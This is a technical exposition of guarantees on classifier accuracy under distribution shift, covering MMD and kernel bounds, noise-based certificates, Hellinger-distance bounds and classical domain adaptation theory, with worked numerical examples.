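One way to guarantee a minimum accuracy is to restrict the kind of shift. If the auditor of the street images knows that only the proportions of day and night have changed, the TV equals the change in the share of night images. That share was 20% in training. If half of 10,000 test images show night, the true share is at most 51.3% with 95% confidence. The TV is then at most 0.313, and the accuracy is at least 0.567.

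The other solution is to restrict how the classifier's errors vary from input to input, so that differences too fine to detect from the samples can have little effect on accuracy.

### A guarantee from MMD

Assume covariate shift, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong at input $x$. This function is the same in source and target, and its averages are the two errors $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_{D^*}$. Suppose $e$ lies in the RKHS of some kernel and has norm at most $\Lambda$. Each average is then the inner product of $e$ with a mean embedding, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

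$$|\varepsilon_D - \varepsilon_{D^*}| = |\langle e,\ \mu_D - \mu_{D^*}\rangle| \le \Lambda \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(D, D^*).$$

The target accuracy is therefore at least $a - \Lambda \cdot \mathrm{MMD}$.

Samples can give an upper bound on the true MMD. With a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, a standard inequality that Ariq and colleagues use shows that the true MMD exceeds the measured one by at most 0.074 with 95% confidence. This margin depends on the sample sizes but not on the number of coordinates. The split of a trillion points does not prevent such a bound, because a kernel of ordinary width and an error function with a small norm both barely distinguish the two halves.

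The guarantee can be exact. If the kernel is 1 for two images of the same type (day or night) and 0 otherwise, the norm of a function is the square root of the sum of its squared values on day and night. The classifier's error is 0.05 by day and 0.40 by night, so its norm is 0.403. The MMD is 0.424. Multiplying the norm by the MMD gives 0.171, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.709.

Ariq and colleagues improve on this by first subtracting a constant from the error function. A constant has the same average under every distribution, so this does not change the difference. Subtracting 0.225 leaves −0.175 by day and 0.175 by night, with norm 0.247. The product is now 0.105, the true loss of accuracy, and the guarantee is 0.775, the true accuracy. The TV inequality guaranteed only 0.58. But the auditor had to know the error on each type of image to compute the norm.

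### Why the norm is the difficulty

For most classifiers nobody knows $\Lambda$, and it can be very large. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step, applied to two single inputs, gives

$$|e(x) - e(x')| = |\langle e,\ \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rangle| \le \|e\|\,\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,x')}$$

for any kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$. If the error probability rises from 0 at $x$ to 1 at $x'$, the norm is at least one divided by the square root. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\kappa$ the values are:

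| Distance over which the error goes from 0 to 1 | Norm is at least | MMD that already allows a change of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ | 1.13 | 0.887 |
| $0.5\kappa$ | 2.06 | 0.485 |
| $0.1\kappa$ | 10.0 | 0.100 |
| $0.01\kappa$ | 100 | 0.010 |

With a norm of 10 and an MMD of 0.1, the inequality allows a classifier's accuracy to fall from 1 to 0. Even if the measured MMD were zero, the sampling margin of 0.074 would still allow a drop of 0.74.

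These are the smallest possible norms. If every input has one definite label, $e$ is always 0 or 1 and jumps wherever a region of correct answers meets a region of mistakes. All functions in a Gaussian RKHS are continuous, so no finite $\Lambda$ exists for such an $e$. Zeng and Lam point out that nonzero polynomials are not in this space either, at least when the inputs fill some region. Constants are polynomials, so if a classifier errs with probability 0.1 everywhere, its $e$ has no finite norm, although covariate shift cannot change its accuracy. Subtracting the constant fixes this case but does not remove jumps.

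One can replace $e$ with a nearby function from the RKHS and add twice the largest gap between them to the bound. If $e$ is continuous, this gap can be arbitrarily small, but the replacement's norm may grow to infinity as the gap shrinks. In a result that Zeng and Lam use for certain smooth functions of $d$ coordinates, the upper limit on the gap shrinks like $(\log R)^{-d/16}$, where $R$ is the largest norm allowed. With 16 coordinates, halving that limit requires squaring $R$.

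A different kernel helps somewhat. Multiplying a kernel by a constant achieves nothing, as Ariq and colleagues show, because MMD grows by the same factor by which the norm shrinks. But some kernels tolerate steep functions better. For $k(x,x') = \exp(-\alpha|x-x'|)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, they prove the exact formula

$$2\,\|g\|^2 = g(0)^2 + g(1)^2 + \int_0^1 \Big(\frac{g'(x)^2}{\alpha} + \alpha\,g(x)^2\Big)\,dx.$$

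With $\alpha = 1$, a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 in the middle of the interval has norm 2.4, and one that rises over a distance of 0.01 has norm 7.1. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the norms for rises this steep are at least 10 and 100, respectively. A jump still has infinite norm, and the formula applies only to one-dimensional inputs.

A smooth network does not guarantee a finite norm, because the average loss at an input also depends on the labels there. In an example from Ariq and colleagues, the loss for each label varies smoothly with the input, but the labels switch abruptly from 0 to 1 halfway along the interval, and the average loss drops by 1/4 at that point. So $\Lambda$ depends on the unknown relation between inputs and labels, and we cannot determine it by inspecting the network.

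### Estimating the norm from data

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of norm and MMD to decide whether a retrained model can replace an old one. In the paper's example, a hospital retrains its model on images from another hospital's new scanners, and the new model must not do worse on the first hospital's patients. The paper bounds the change in loss on the original data by a sum of terms. Two measure the gap between each model's loss on its training sample and its true loss, one measures how much the models' outputs differ, and the rest measure the shift.

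They assume covariate shift and prove the inequality above, with the expected loss in place of the error probability. They record the new model's losses on held-out examples and fit a function to them by kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the function's norm. They then use the fitted function's norm in place of $\Lambda$, rather than deriving a value from anything known about the model. They present this norm as a way of scaling the MMD term, "not as a certified upper bound".

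The norm of the fitted function can't be relied on as an upper bound on the true function's norm, because the penalty keeps it down. By an inequality in Ariq and colleagues' paper, the squared norm of the fit never exceeds the mean squared loss divided by $4\lambda$. The estimate is therefore finite even when the true function jumps and has no finite norm. TRACE's version based on the Wasserstein distance has a similar gap, because the theorem requires the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, but the method uses the 99th percentile of the slopes on held-out data.

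On artificial data, the computed bounds rose and fell with the true change in loss but were far larger. For two clouds of points moved by one unit, the loss changed by 0.71 and the bound was 32.7. Nearly all of that bound came from the difference between the models' outputs, and only 0.008 came from the MMD term. The bound is vacuous because Anjidani and colleagues clip the network's outputs to between −10 and 10, so a two-class loss cannot exceed about 20. For two interlocking crescents under a severe warp, the loss changed by 0.33 and the bound was 17.7, of which the MMD term contributed 5.7. The Spearman correlation between the true change in loss and a ranking score built from the same quantities was 0.98 for the clouds and 0.76 for the crescents.

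They also tested it on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other images of the same kinds of objects. A network trained on photographs then learned from small batches of paintings, and one selection rule chose the batches to minimize MMD. The MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098 over five rounds, while the change in error on photographs rose from 3.35 to 4.48 percentage points. The reported ratios of bound to true change, between 5.6 and 29.8, are of little use for judging how tight the bound is, because they divide a score based on network outputs by a number of percentage points.

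The best result came from 20 candidate models retrained on sketches. The score ranked them by how much they reduced accuracy on photographs, with a correlation of 0.944, and one threshold separated harmful from harmless candidates perfectly. But the MMD was almost the same for all 20, so the ranking came from the difference in outputs. TRACE may well be useful for choosing between models, but this experiment does not test the kernel guarantee.

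### MMD balls and the direction of the shift

Ariq and colleagues treat the norm more strictly. They ask whether an updated classifier has a lower target error than the current one, and they apply the inequality to the difference between the two error functions. They write this difference as a constant, plus a function $g$ with norm at most $B$, plus a remainder that is at most $r$ at every possible input. Then

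$$\text{target excess} \le \text{source excess} + B\cdot\mathrm{MMD} + 2r + \nu,$$

where the excess is the new classifier's error minus the old one's, and $\nu$ allows for changes in the label probabilities. All of $B$, $r$ and $\nu$ must be valid for the whole population. They state explicitly that a norm from ridge regression does not qualify, and neither does a small remainder on a sample. They also prove that unlabeled inputs can never limit $\nu$, for the same reason that comparing inputs misses flipped labels.

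The bound covers every target distribution within a given MMD of the source, a set known as an MMD ball. The ball always contains the source, so an update that is worse on the source can never pass, even if it is much better on the actual target.

Their example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and the label equals the input 98% of the time. In the source, 20% of inputs are 1, and in the target, 80% are. The old classifier always predicts 0 and the new one always predicts 1. The new classifier's error is 0.576 higher than the old one's on the source and 0.576 lower on the target. Here $B$ is 1.358 and the MMD is 0.849, so the upper bound on the difference in target error is 0.576 + 1.152 = 1.728, although this difference cannot exceed 1.

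Since $g$ is known in this example, one can measure how its average changes between source and target. The change is −1.152, which gives an exact bound of −0.576. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and an allowance for sampling error, the bound was 1.817 using the ball and −0.486 using the measured direction. In 1,000 repetitions, the ball bound never accepted the update and the directional bound always did. The directional bound also accepted two learned updates on inputs with eight possible values, in all 100 repetitions for each. It rejected a smaller improvement of 0.098 because the bound averaged +0.038.

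These successes depend on having a small number of possible inputs with known label probabilities. When the forest records were sorted into 32 groups, adapting a classifier from one wilderness area to another raised the error by 2.75 percentage points on average. The certificate blocked every update that raised the error, but it also blocked the helpful ones. When the researchers tested updates directly on 10,000 labeled target records, they could accept an update in 80% of runs for one pair of areas, with the records sorted into eight groups.

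Grouping can also break the covariate shift assumption, even when it holds for the original inputs. If night images go from mostly clear to mostly rainy, the label probabilities within the "night" group may change, although those for each individual image stay the same.

The method gave no useful result for neural networks on photographs. Ariq and colleagues took a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and adapted it to blurred, foggy or noisy versions of the photos with TENT, a method that updates a network on unlabeled test images. TENT reduced the average error from 30.8% to 13.4%, yet the bound rejected all 27 updates. In the noisiest case, the error fell by 46.5 points, while the bound allowed an increase of up to 88.6 points. They grouped the network's features into 32 clusters, but the network does not behave uniformly within a cluster, so the theorem did not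 apply. They report the experiment as a limitation and note that earlier work had found guarantees from MMD vacuous in practice.

### Adding random changes to the input

The kernel approach needs a classifier whose errors vary smoothly. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar and colleagues create such a classifier from any given one by randomly altering each input, for example by adding noise, before passing it to the original classifier. Their guarantee applies to this randomized classifier.

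The proof compares two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same label. The randomized classifier's chance of being right on each input is the average, over the altered versions of that input, of a function with values between 0 and 1. By the TV inequality, the two chances differ by at most the TV between the two sets of altered versions.

Next, choose an increasing concave function $\psi$ such that this TV is at most $\psi(d)$ when the inputs are a distance $d$ apart. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, the TV itself is

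$$\psi(d) = 2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable.

Finally, suppose the Wasserstein distance between source and target is at most $\epsilon$. One can then pair source examples with target examples of the same label so that the average distance within a pair is at most $\epsilon$. Because $\psi$ is concave, its average over the pairs is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. Hence

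$$|\mathrm{Acc}_D - \mathrm{Acc}_{D^*}| \le \psi(\epsilon).$$

If inputs move by an average of half the noise's standard deviation, accuracy changes by at most 0.197. For a full standard deviation, the limit is 0.383. More noise tightens the guarantee, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers the source accuracy from which the limit is subtracted.

The noise removes the need to know the norm. The randomized classifier's accuracy cannot change faster than $\psi$ allows, and $\psi$ depends only on the noise. This limit holds however abruptly the original network's outputs change, and it doesn't require knowing the network's architecture.

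The theorem instead restricts the shift by requiring every target example to be an altered source example that has kept its label. The distance between examples with different labels is infinite, so even a slight change in class proportions makes the Wasserstein distance infinite and voids the guarantee.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, distance is the change in color balance, in hue, or in brightness and saturation. For the first two, a randomization removes the shift completely. If the classifier keeps only one randomly chosen color channel and rescales it, changing the image's color balance beforehand makes no difference, so $\psi$ is 0. The certified accuracy is then 87.1% for color balance shifts of any size. Rotating all hues by a random angle certifies an accuracy of 87.9% for any shift in hue. These values hold with 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds to compute from 100,000 samples.

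The natural-shift certificates rely on an assumed distance. The paper plots certified accuracy against a hypothetical $\epsilon$, and where it compares the certificates with measured accuracy, the researchers generated the shift themselves and calculated its size. For an attack that modifies images, the average size of the modifications is an upper limit on the distance, and the attacker may modify some images more than others. No such calculation is available for a new collection of photographs. Two independent samples contain no recolored copies of the same photo, so the color distance between them is infinite. With the ordinary distance between pixel values, the sample estimate converges very slowly. At the rate Zeng and Lam give, halving the margin of error takes $2^d$ times as much data for inputs with $d$ coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

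More recent work has looked for a distance that can be bounded from above using samples. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* proposes a relaxed form of TV with nontrivial upper and lower bounds that need no assumptions about the distributions. One way to blur a distribution is to add noise to the inputs. If a classifier adds the same noise to its inputs, only differences that remain after the noise can affect it. An upper bound on the TV between the noised training and test distributions, labels included, would therefore guarantee this classifier a minimum accuracy based on a measured distance. The guarantee would not cover the original classifier, which can still be affected by differences that the noise would remove.

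### A guarantee for any classifier from the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, leave the classifier as it is and assume nothing about smoothness. They restrict the shift through the Hellinger distance $H$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap:

$$H^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{f_D\, f_{D^*}}.$$

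Their theorem has a geometric proof for classification error. The square root of a density is a vector of length 1, because its square has total area 1. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the source and target vectors, so that $\cos\theta = 1 - H^2$. The source error is the squared length of the part of the source vector that lies on misclassified examples. The source vector therefore makes an angle $\varphi$ with the space of correctly classified examples, where $\sin^2\varphi = \varepsilon_D$. For the target vector this angle is at most $\varphi + \theta$, and so

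$$\varepsilon_{D^*} \le \sin^2(\varphi + \theta)$$

as long as $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees. Multiplied out, this is the formula that Weber and colleagues derive by algebra from a matrix of inner products:

$$\varepsilon_{D^*} \le \varepsilon_D + 2\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_D(1-\varepsilon_D)} + \sin^2\theta\,(1 - 2\varepsilon_D).$$

For other bounded losses, the bound requires both the mean and the variance of the loss on the source. Classification error is either 0 or 1 on each example, so its mean determines its variance. No better bound is possible from the source error and $H$ alone, because reweighting the right and wrong answers can produce a target that reaches this one.

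| Hellinger distance | Guaranteed accuracy if source accuracy is 0.99 | Guaranteed accuracy if source accuracy is 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.971 | 0.830 |
| 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.463 | 0.225 |

For the street images, $H$ is 0.227 and the guaranteed minimum accuracy is 0.609. That is a little better than the 0.58 from TV, but well below the true accuracy of 0.775. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because it must hold for every shift of that size, including ones that replace correctly classified images with misclassified ones within the day and night groups.

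The method needs only the classifier's losses on a source sample, so it works for large models. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and to language models that classify reviews and pairs of sentences. All their guarantees hold with 99% confidence, and they report the first nonvacuous guarantees of this kind at the scale of ImageNet. In a test on artificial data, two older guarantees based on the Wasserstein distance became looser as the network grew, because they depend on how quickly the network's output or gradients can change, while the Hellinger guarantee was practically unaffected.

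Weber and colleagues plotted these general certificates against a range of values of $H$, without measuring it. They could calculate $H$ in two special cases, including label shift, where it follows from the class proportions. They generated 100,000 random sets of class proportions for CIFAR-10 and for the reviews, and the measured losses stayed within the bounds by a clear margin.

For the other case, they colored handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and swapped the colors at test time. The classifier had learned to rely on color, so it failed on the swapped digits. They then tested mixtures in which a share $\gamma$ of the images had the training colors and the rest had swapped colors, which gives $H^2 = 1 - \sqrt\gamma$. The certificates were quite tight, but the design makes this almost inevitable. If a classifier is always right on the training colors and always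 wrong on the swapped ones, the formula bounds its error by $1-\gamma$, which is the true error.

Weber and colleagues called estimating the Hellinger distance $H$ from data largely an open problem. The 2026 result on TV rules out a general solution. TV is never larger than $\sin\theta$, so a proof that $H$ is small would also prove that TV is small, and this cannot be proved from samples without assumptions about the distributions. Using the guarantee therefore requires getting $H$ from knowledge of the shift, such as the class proportions or the share of altered images.

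## How do these bounds compare with classical domain adaptation theory?

Samples alone cannot prove that two arbitrary distributions have a small TV distance. Classical domain adaptation theory studies classifiers trained on one distribution and applied to another, called the target. It avoids this problem by fixing a class of classifiers in advance, such as all linear ones, and comparing the distributions only on events that matter for that class. Samples can then give an upper bound on this restricted distance, but the guarantee includes an extra term that depends on the target labels.

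Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced this approach in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and gave the bound its standard form in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

### Deriving the bound

Let $H$ be a class of classifiers with two labels. The inputs on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree form an event, and measuring its probability takes no labels. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap in the probability of such an event:

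$$d_{H\Delta H}(D, D^*) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|P_D[h \ne h'] - P_{D^*}[h \ne h']\big|.$$

Half the divergence is therefore the largest gap between training and test averages over a restricted set of functions, each equal to 1 where two classifiers in $H$ disagree and 0 elsewhere. It never exceeds the TV distance between the training and test inputs.

The bound also needs the joint error $\lambda$, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves. Call that classifier $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree, so

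$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \varepsilon_{D^*}(h^*) + P_{D^*}[h \ne h^*].$$

Moving the disagreement from the target to the source costs at most half the divergence:

$$P_{D^*}[h \ne h^*] \le P_D[h \ne h^*] + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}.$$

On the source, the two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $P_D[h \ne h^*]$ is at most $\varepsilon_D(h) + \varepsilon_D(h^*)$. The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$, and

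$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \varepsilon_D(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(D, D^*) + \lambda.$$

For a classifier with source accuracy $p$, the classical bound guarantees a target accuracy of at least $p - \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} - \lambda$. Under covariate shift, the TV inequality guarantees $p - \mathrm{TV}$, so the classical bound is stronger only if half the divergence is smaller than the TV by more than $\lambda$. For the street images, suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on 5% of both day and night images, so that $\lambda = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$. Half the divergence can be at most the TV, which is 0.3. If it equals 0.3, the classical bound guarantees 0.88 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.48, compared with 0.58 from TV. The classical bound is stronger only if half the divergence is below 0.2. A richer class usually has a smaller $\lambda$, but its classifiers can disagree on more kinds of events,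 which brings half the divergence closer to the TV.

### Limiting the divergence from above

The benefit of the restriction is that samples can prove the divergence small. How many samples this takes depends on the VC dimension $v$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With $m$ unlabeled inputs from each distribution, a lemma of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues implies that half the true divergence exceeds half the measured one by at most

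$$2\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Their theorem has a 4 in front, which is valid but twice what the lemma requires.) For classifiers that split a line at one threshold, $v$ is 1, and 10,000 inputs from each side give a margin of 0.097 at 95% confidence. No such margin exists for TV.

Measuring the divergence means finding the two classifiers in $H$ whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two samples. This amounts to training a domain classifier that labels a point "target" exactly when two classifiers in $H$ disagree, or exactly when they agree. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most hypothesis classes, so Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximate it with ordinary training methods. If the domain classifier is suboptimal, the estimated distance is too small. An upper bound on overlap is still valid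 in that case, but the domain adaptation guarantee can be false.

### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalize the distance to any loss $\ell$, such as the squared error in regression:

$$\mathrm{disc}(D, D^*) = \max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\mathbb{E}_D[\ell(h,h')] - \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[\ell(h,h')]\big|.$$

For classification error, this discrepancy distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. They also replace $\lambda$. Let $h_D$ be the classifier in $H$ with the lowest source error and $h_{D^*}$ the one with the lowest target error. Then

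$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \varepsilon_{D^*}(h_{D^*}) + P_D[h \ne h_D] + P_D[h_D \ne h_{D^*}] + \mathrm{disc}(D, D^*).$$

The proof compares $h$ with $h_{D^*}$ on the target, moves their disagreement to the source, and splits it there by going through $h_D$.

The bound of Mansour and colleagues can be a third of the bound with $\lambda$. If the class contains a single classifier with an error of 0.1 on both distributions, the discrepancy is 0 and the bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.1, which is the true error. The bound with $\lambda$ gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In other cases the bound with $\lambda$ is better. Suppose the class contains two classifiers that disagree on 20% of the inputs in both distributions and are right everywhere else, so the discrepancy is again 0. Classifier A has an error of 0.09 on the source and 0.11 on the target, and classifier B has an error of 0.11 on the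 source and 0.09 on the target. For B, the bound with $\lambda$ gives 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.31, and the bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.49. Both bounds need target labels, since nobody can identify $h_{D^*}$ or measure its error without them.

### Why λ needs target labels

The joint error includes a target error, which cannot be computed from inputs alone. The discrepancy can be much smaller than the TV. Suppose 100 source points and 100 target points alternate along a line, and the class consists of threshold classifiers, which answer 1 below some value $t$ and 0 from $t$ on. Two such classifiers disagree only between their thresholds, and the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one. The discrepancy is therefore 0.01, while the TV is 1.

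Now let every source label be 0. If every target label is also 0, the classifier that always answers 0 makes no mistakes, and $\lambda$ is 0. If every target label is 1, the best threshold classifies one more of the 200 points correctly than a constant answer does, and $\lambda$ is 0.99. The labeled source data and the unlabeled target data are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them can distinguish $\lambda = 0$ from $\lambda = 0.99$. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both distributions.

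As with $q$, the target labels needed to compute $\lambda$ would also be enough to compute the target accuracy. Without those labels, one can sometimes show that $\lambda$ is large, but not that it is small. It is at least the lowest source error in the hypothesis class, and the limits on summed errors from class proportions also apply to it. Any claim that $\lambda$ is small has to rest on knowledge of the task. For spam filters, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assume that users generally agree on what is spam.

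This matters for methods that change the features, because new features also change $\lambda$. Wu and colleagues note that domain-adversarial training is often justified as minimizing the other two terms in such a bound, the source error and the divergence. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, aligning the features matches points that have opposite labels, which reduces the divergence to 0 but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

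### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee low target error without both a small $\lambda$ and a small divergence, even under covariate shift. This holds even if the algorithm receives any number of labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs and may output any classifier.

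The proof for $\lambda$ uses the alternating points. Any classifier the learner outputs misclassifies each target point under exactly one of the two labelings, so its target errors under the two labelings sum to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The learner cannot know which labeling it faces. Therefore, however small the divergence is required to be, there are distributions on which every learner, for some labeling, has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

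In the other theorem, $\lambda$ is small and the divergence can be large. Its construction builds on an example that also shows a danger in reweighting, which Mansour and colleagues had proposed as a way to reduce the discrepancy. In the example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold classifier for the source switches from 1 to 0 at 0.7. It has a source error of 0.1 and predicts 0 on every target input. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only examples above 0.9, all with label 1, so the classifier trained on them predicts 1 on every target input.

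| Target labels | λ | Target error after ordinary training | Target error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| All 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner receives the same data in both rows. In the row with target label 0, the same inputs have different labels in source and target, which violates covariate shift. The full proof avoids this violation by letting source and target points alternate between 0.9 and 1.

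A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough for simple training on the source to succeed, without assuming covariate shift. This does not contradict the TV guarantee, which needs only covariate shift and a small TV, because the alternating points have the largest possible TV despite their small divergence. The theorems concern the worst labeling, so they do not imply that adaptation usually fails.

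Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these samples can be unlabeled target inputs, which are easier to obtain.

### A classifier with no errors and no guarantee

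Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 0.5 and 0 above. The threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes on either distribution, so $\lambda$ is 0. The thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the discrepancy is 1, its maximum. The upper bound on its target error is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is vacuous.

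The overlap is 0 here, so the upper bound from overlap reduces to $q$, the accuracy on the shifted part, which is 1. Both bounds are true, but neither rules out any accuracy.

Other target labels change $\lambda$ and $q$ but not the distance. The table keeps the classifier with its threshold at 0.5:

| Target labels | λ | q | Guaranteed accuracy | Upper bound on accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
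| All 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 below 1.5, then 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The upper bound is exact in every row only because $q$ is the target accuracy when the overlap is 0. The joint error is less specific, since it is 0.5 both for a classifier that is right half the time and for one that is always wrong. Reweighting cannot fix the guarantee either. Mansour and colleagues prove that if the class can single out a region without source examples, the discrepancy is at least that region's share of the target, whatever the weights. Here, such a region contains the whole target.

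The guarantee becomes useful when the shift is small. If target inputs are uniform between 0.1 and 1.1 and the labeling rule stays the same, the discrepancy is 0.1 and the guaranteed accuracy is 0.9. The upper bound is still 1, because the classifier labels the new inputs correctly.

### The two kinds of bound side by side

With $p$ for the source accuracy and $U$ for the upper bound on overlap, the comparison is:

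| | Classical guarantee | Upper bound from overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under covariate shift | Target accuracy is at least $p - \mathrm{disc} - \lambda$ | Target accuracy is at most $q + (1-q)\min(p, U)$ |
| Test functions | Disagreements between two classifiers in the class | Any function with values between 0 and 1 |
| What samples must prove | No test function has a gap above a certain size | Some test function has a gap of at least a certain size |
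| Unknown quantity | λ, which is the same for every classifier in the class | q, which belongs to one classifier |
| Effect of adding test functions | Can only loosen the guarantee | Can only tighten the bound |
| Distance underestimated | Guarantee may be false | Bound stays true but is looser |
| Distance overestimated | Guarantee stays true but is looser | Bound may be false |
| Unknown quantity underestimated | Guarantee may be false | Bound may be false |

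A measurement that is safe to use in one bound can therefore be unsafe in the other. If we ignore sampling error, a domain classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 proves that the overlap is at most 0.6. It does not prove that the discrepancy is at most 0.4, because a better domain classifier of the required form might reach 0.9. The effect described for adding test functions also leaves out sampling error, which grows when one searches over more of them.

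### Replacing λ with a measurable label shift

Some newer bounds drop $\lambda$ and measure the change in labels separately. One version adds the average difference between the source and target labeling rules, but this difference is undefined if some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions. Chen and Xia proposed a way to avoid this problem in 2025 and extended it in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

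They first match source inputs to target inputs by optimal transport, with a small entropy term that makes the matching unique. The covariate shift $S_X$ is the cost of this matching, essentially the Wasserstein distance between the inputs. The concept shift $S_{Y|X}$ is the average distance between the label distributions of matched inputs, which exist even if the two distributions never overlap. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L_1$ per unit of change in the label and $L_2$ per unit of change in the classifier's output, and the output changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of change in the input. Then the losses on two matched examples differ by at most the sum of these effects, and averaging gives

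$$\varepsilon_{D^*}(h) \le \varepsilon_D(h) + L_h L_2\, S_X + L_1\, S_{Y|X}.$$

The concept term can be positive even when the labeling rule doesn't change. If the rule stays the same in the threshold example, every target label is 0 and half the source labels are 1, so $S_{Y|X}$ is 0.5 for any matching. The covariate shift is 1. A hard threshold has no finite $L_h$, and a classifier whose output falls gradually from 1 to 0 within the source range has an $L_h$ of at least 1. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is at least 1.5.

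Chen and Xia call their bound estimable, and one can estimate each shift from samples. But the estimate of the concept shift uses target labels, so the bound is more useful for explaining a loss of accuracy than for predicting one.

Chen and Xia's estimate of the covariate shift also shows why the direction of a bound matters. The usual sample estimate of the transport distance is far too high when inputs have many coordinates, so a guarantee that uses it remains true but is useless. They correct for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distance between halves of the same sample. The result is closer to the true distance but can be too low, in which case a guarantee that uses it can fail.

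In their experiments, the estimated bound mostly followed the true error. One network was trained on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature stability of enzymes, then tested on each of 120 other families. The bounds tended to lie just above the measured errors, and much of the bound came from the concept term. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was looser but rose and fell with the test error.

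### Letting the learner refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, keep $\lambda$ but avoid computing the discrepancy, for which all known algorithms take exponential time even for linear classifiers. Their learner may refuse to output a classifier. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

1. If it accepts, its classifier has a low target error.
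2. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

In the simplest case, one classifier in the class is right on both distributions, so $\lambda$ is 0. In the threshold example, 1,000 labeled source examples then typically narrow the true threshold to a gap about 0.002 wide around 0.5. Every threshold in this gap labels all target inputs 0, so the learner can accept and guarantee an error of 0, where the classical bound was vacuous. Klivans and colleagues apply this idea to linear classifiers by checking how many test inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree.

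Another of their methods compares averages, as mean embeddings do, with products of coordinates as features. Let $g$ be 1 where two classifiers disagree, and suppose a polynomial $u$ lies above $g$ everywhere but exceeds it by only $\epsilon$ on average over the source. If the averages of all the features in $u$ match closely enough, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D^*}[g] \le \mathbb{E}_{D^*}[u] \approx \mathbb{E}_D[u] \le \mathbb{E}_D[g] + \epsilon.$$

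A polynomial below $g$ gives the opposite inequality, so a finite list of averages can put an upper bound on the gap in $g$. The kernel guarantee required the error function itself to be smooth, but here $g$ may jump, as long as such polynomials exist. To ensure that they do, Klivans and colleagues assume a known source distribution, such as a normal one, but allow any target distribution. Their algorithm uses a stricter version of the condition, with squared differences.

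If no classifier is right on both distributions, the error is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of $\lambda$ plus a chosen $\epsilon$, and some dependence on $\lambda$ is provably unavoidable. The running time can also be long. For general linear classifiers with $d$ normally distributed inputs, it is $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 100. If $\lambda$ is 0, the exponent drops to the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

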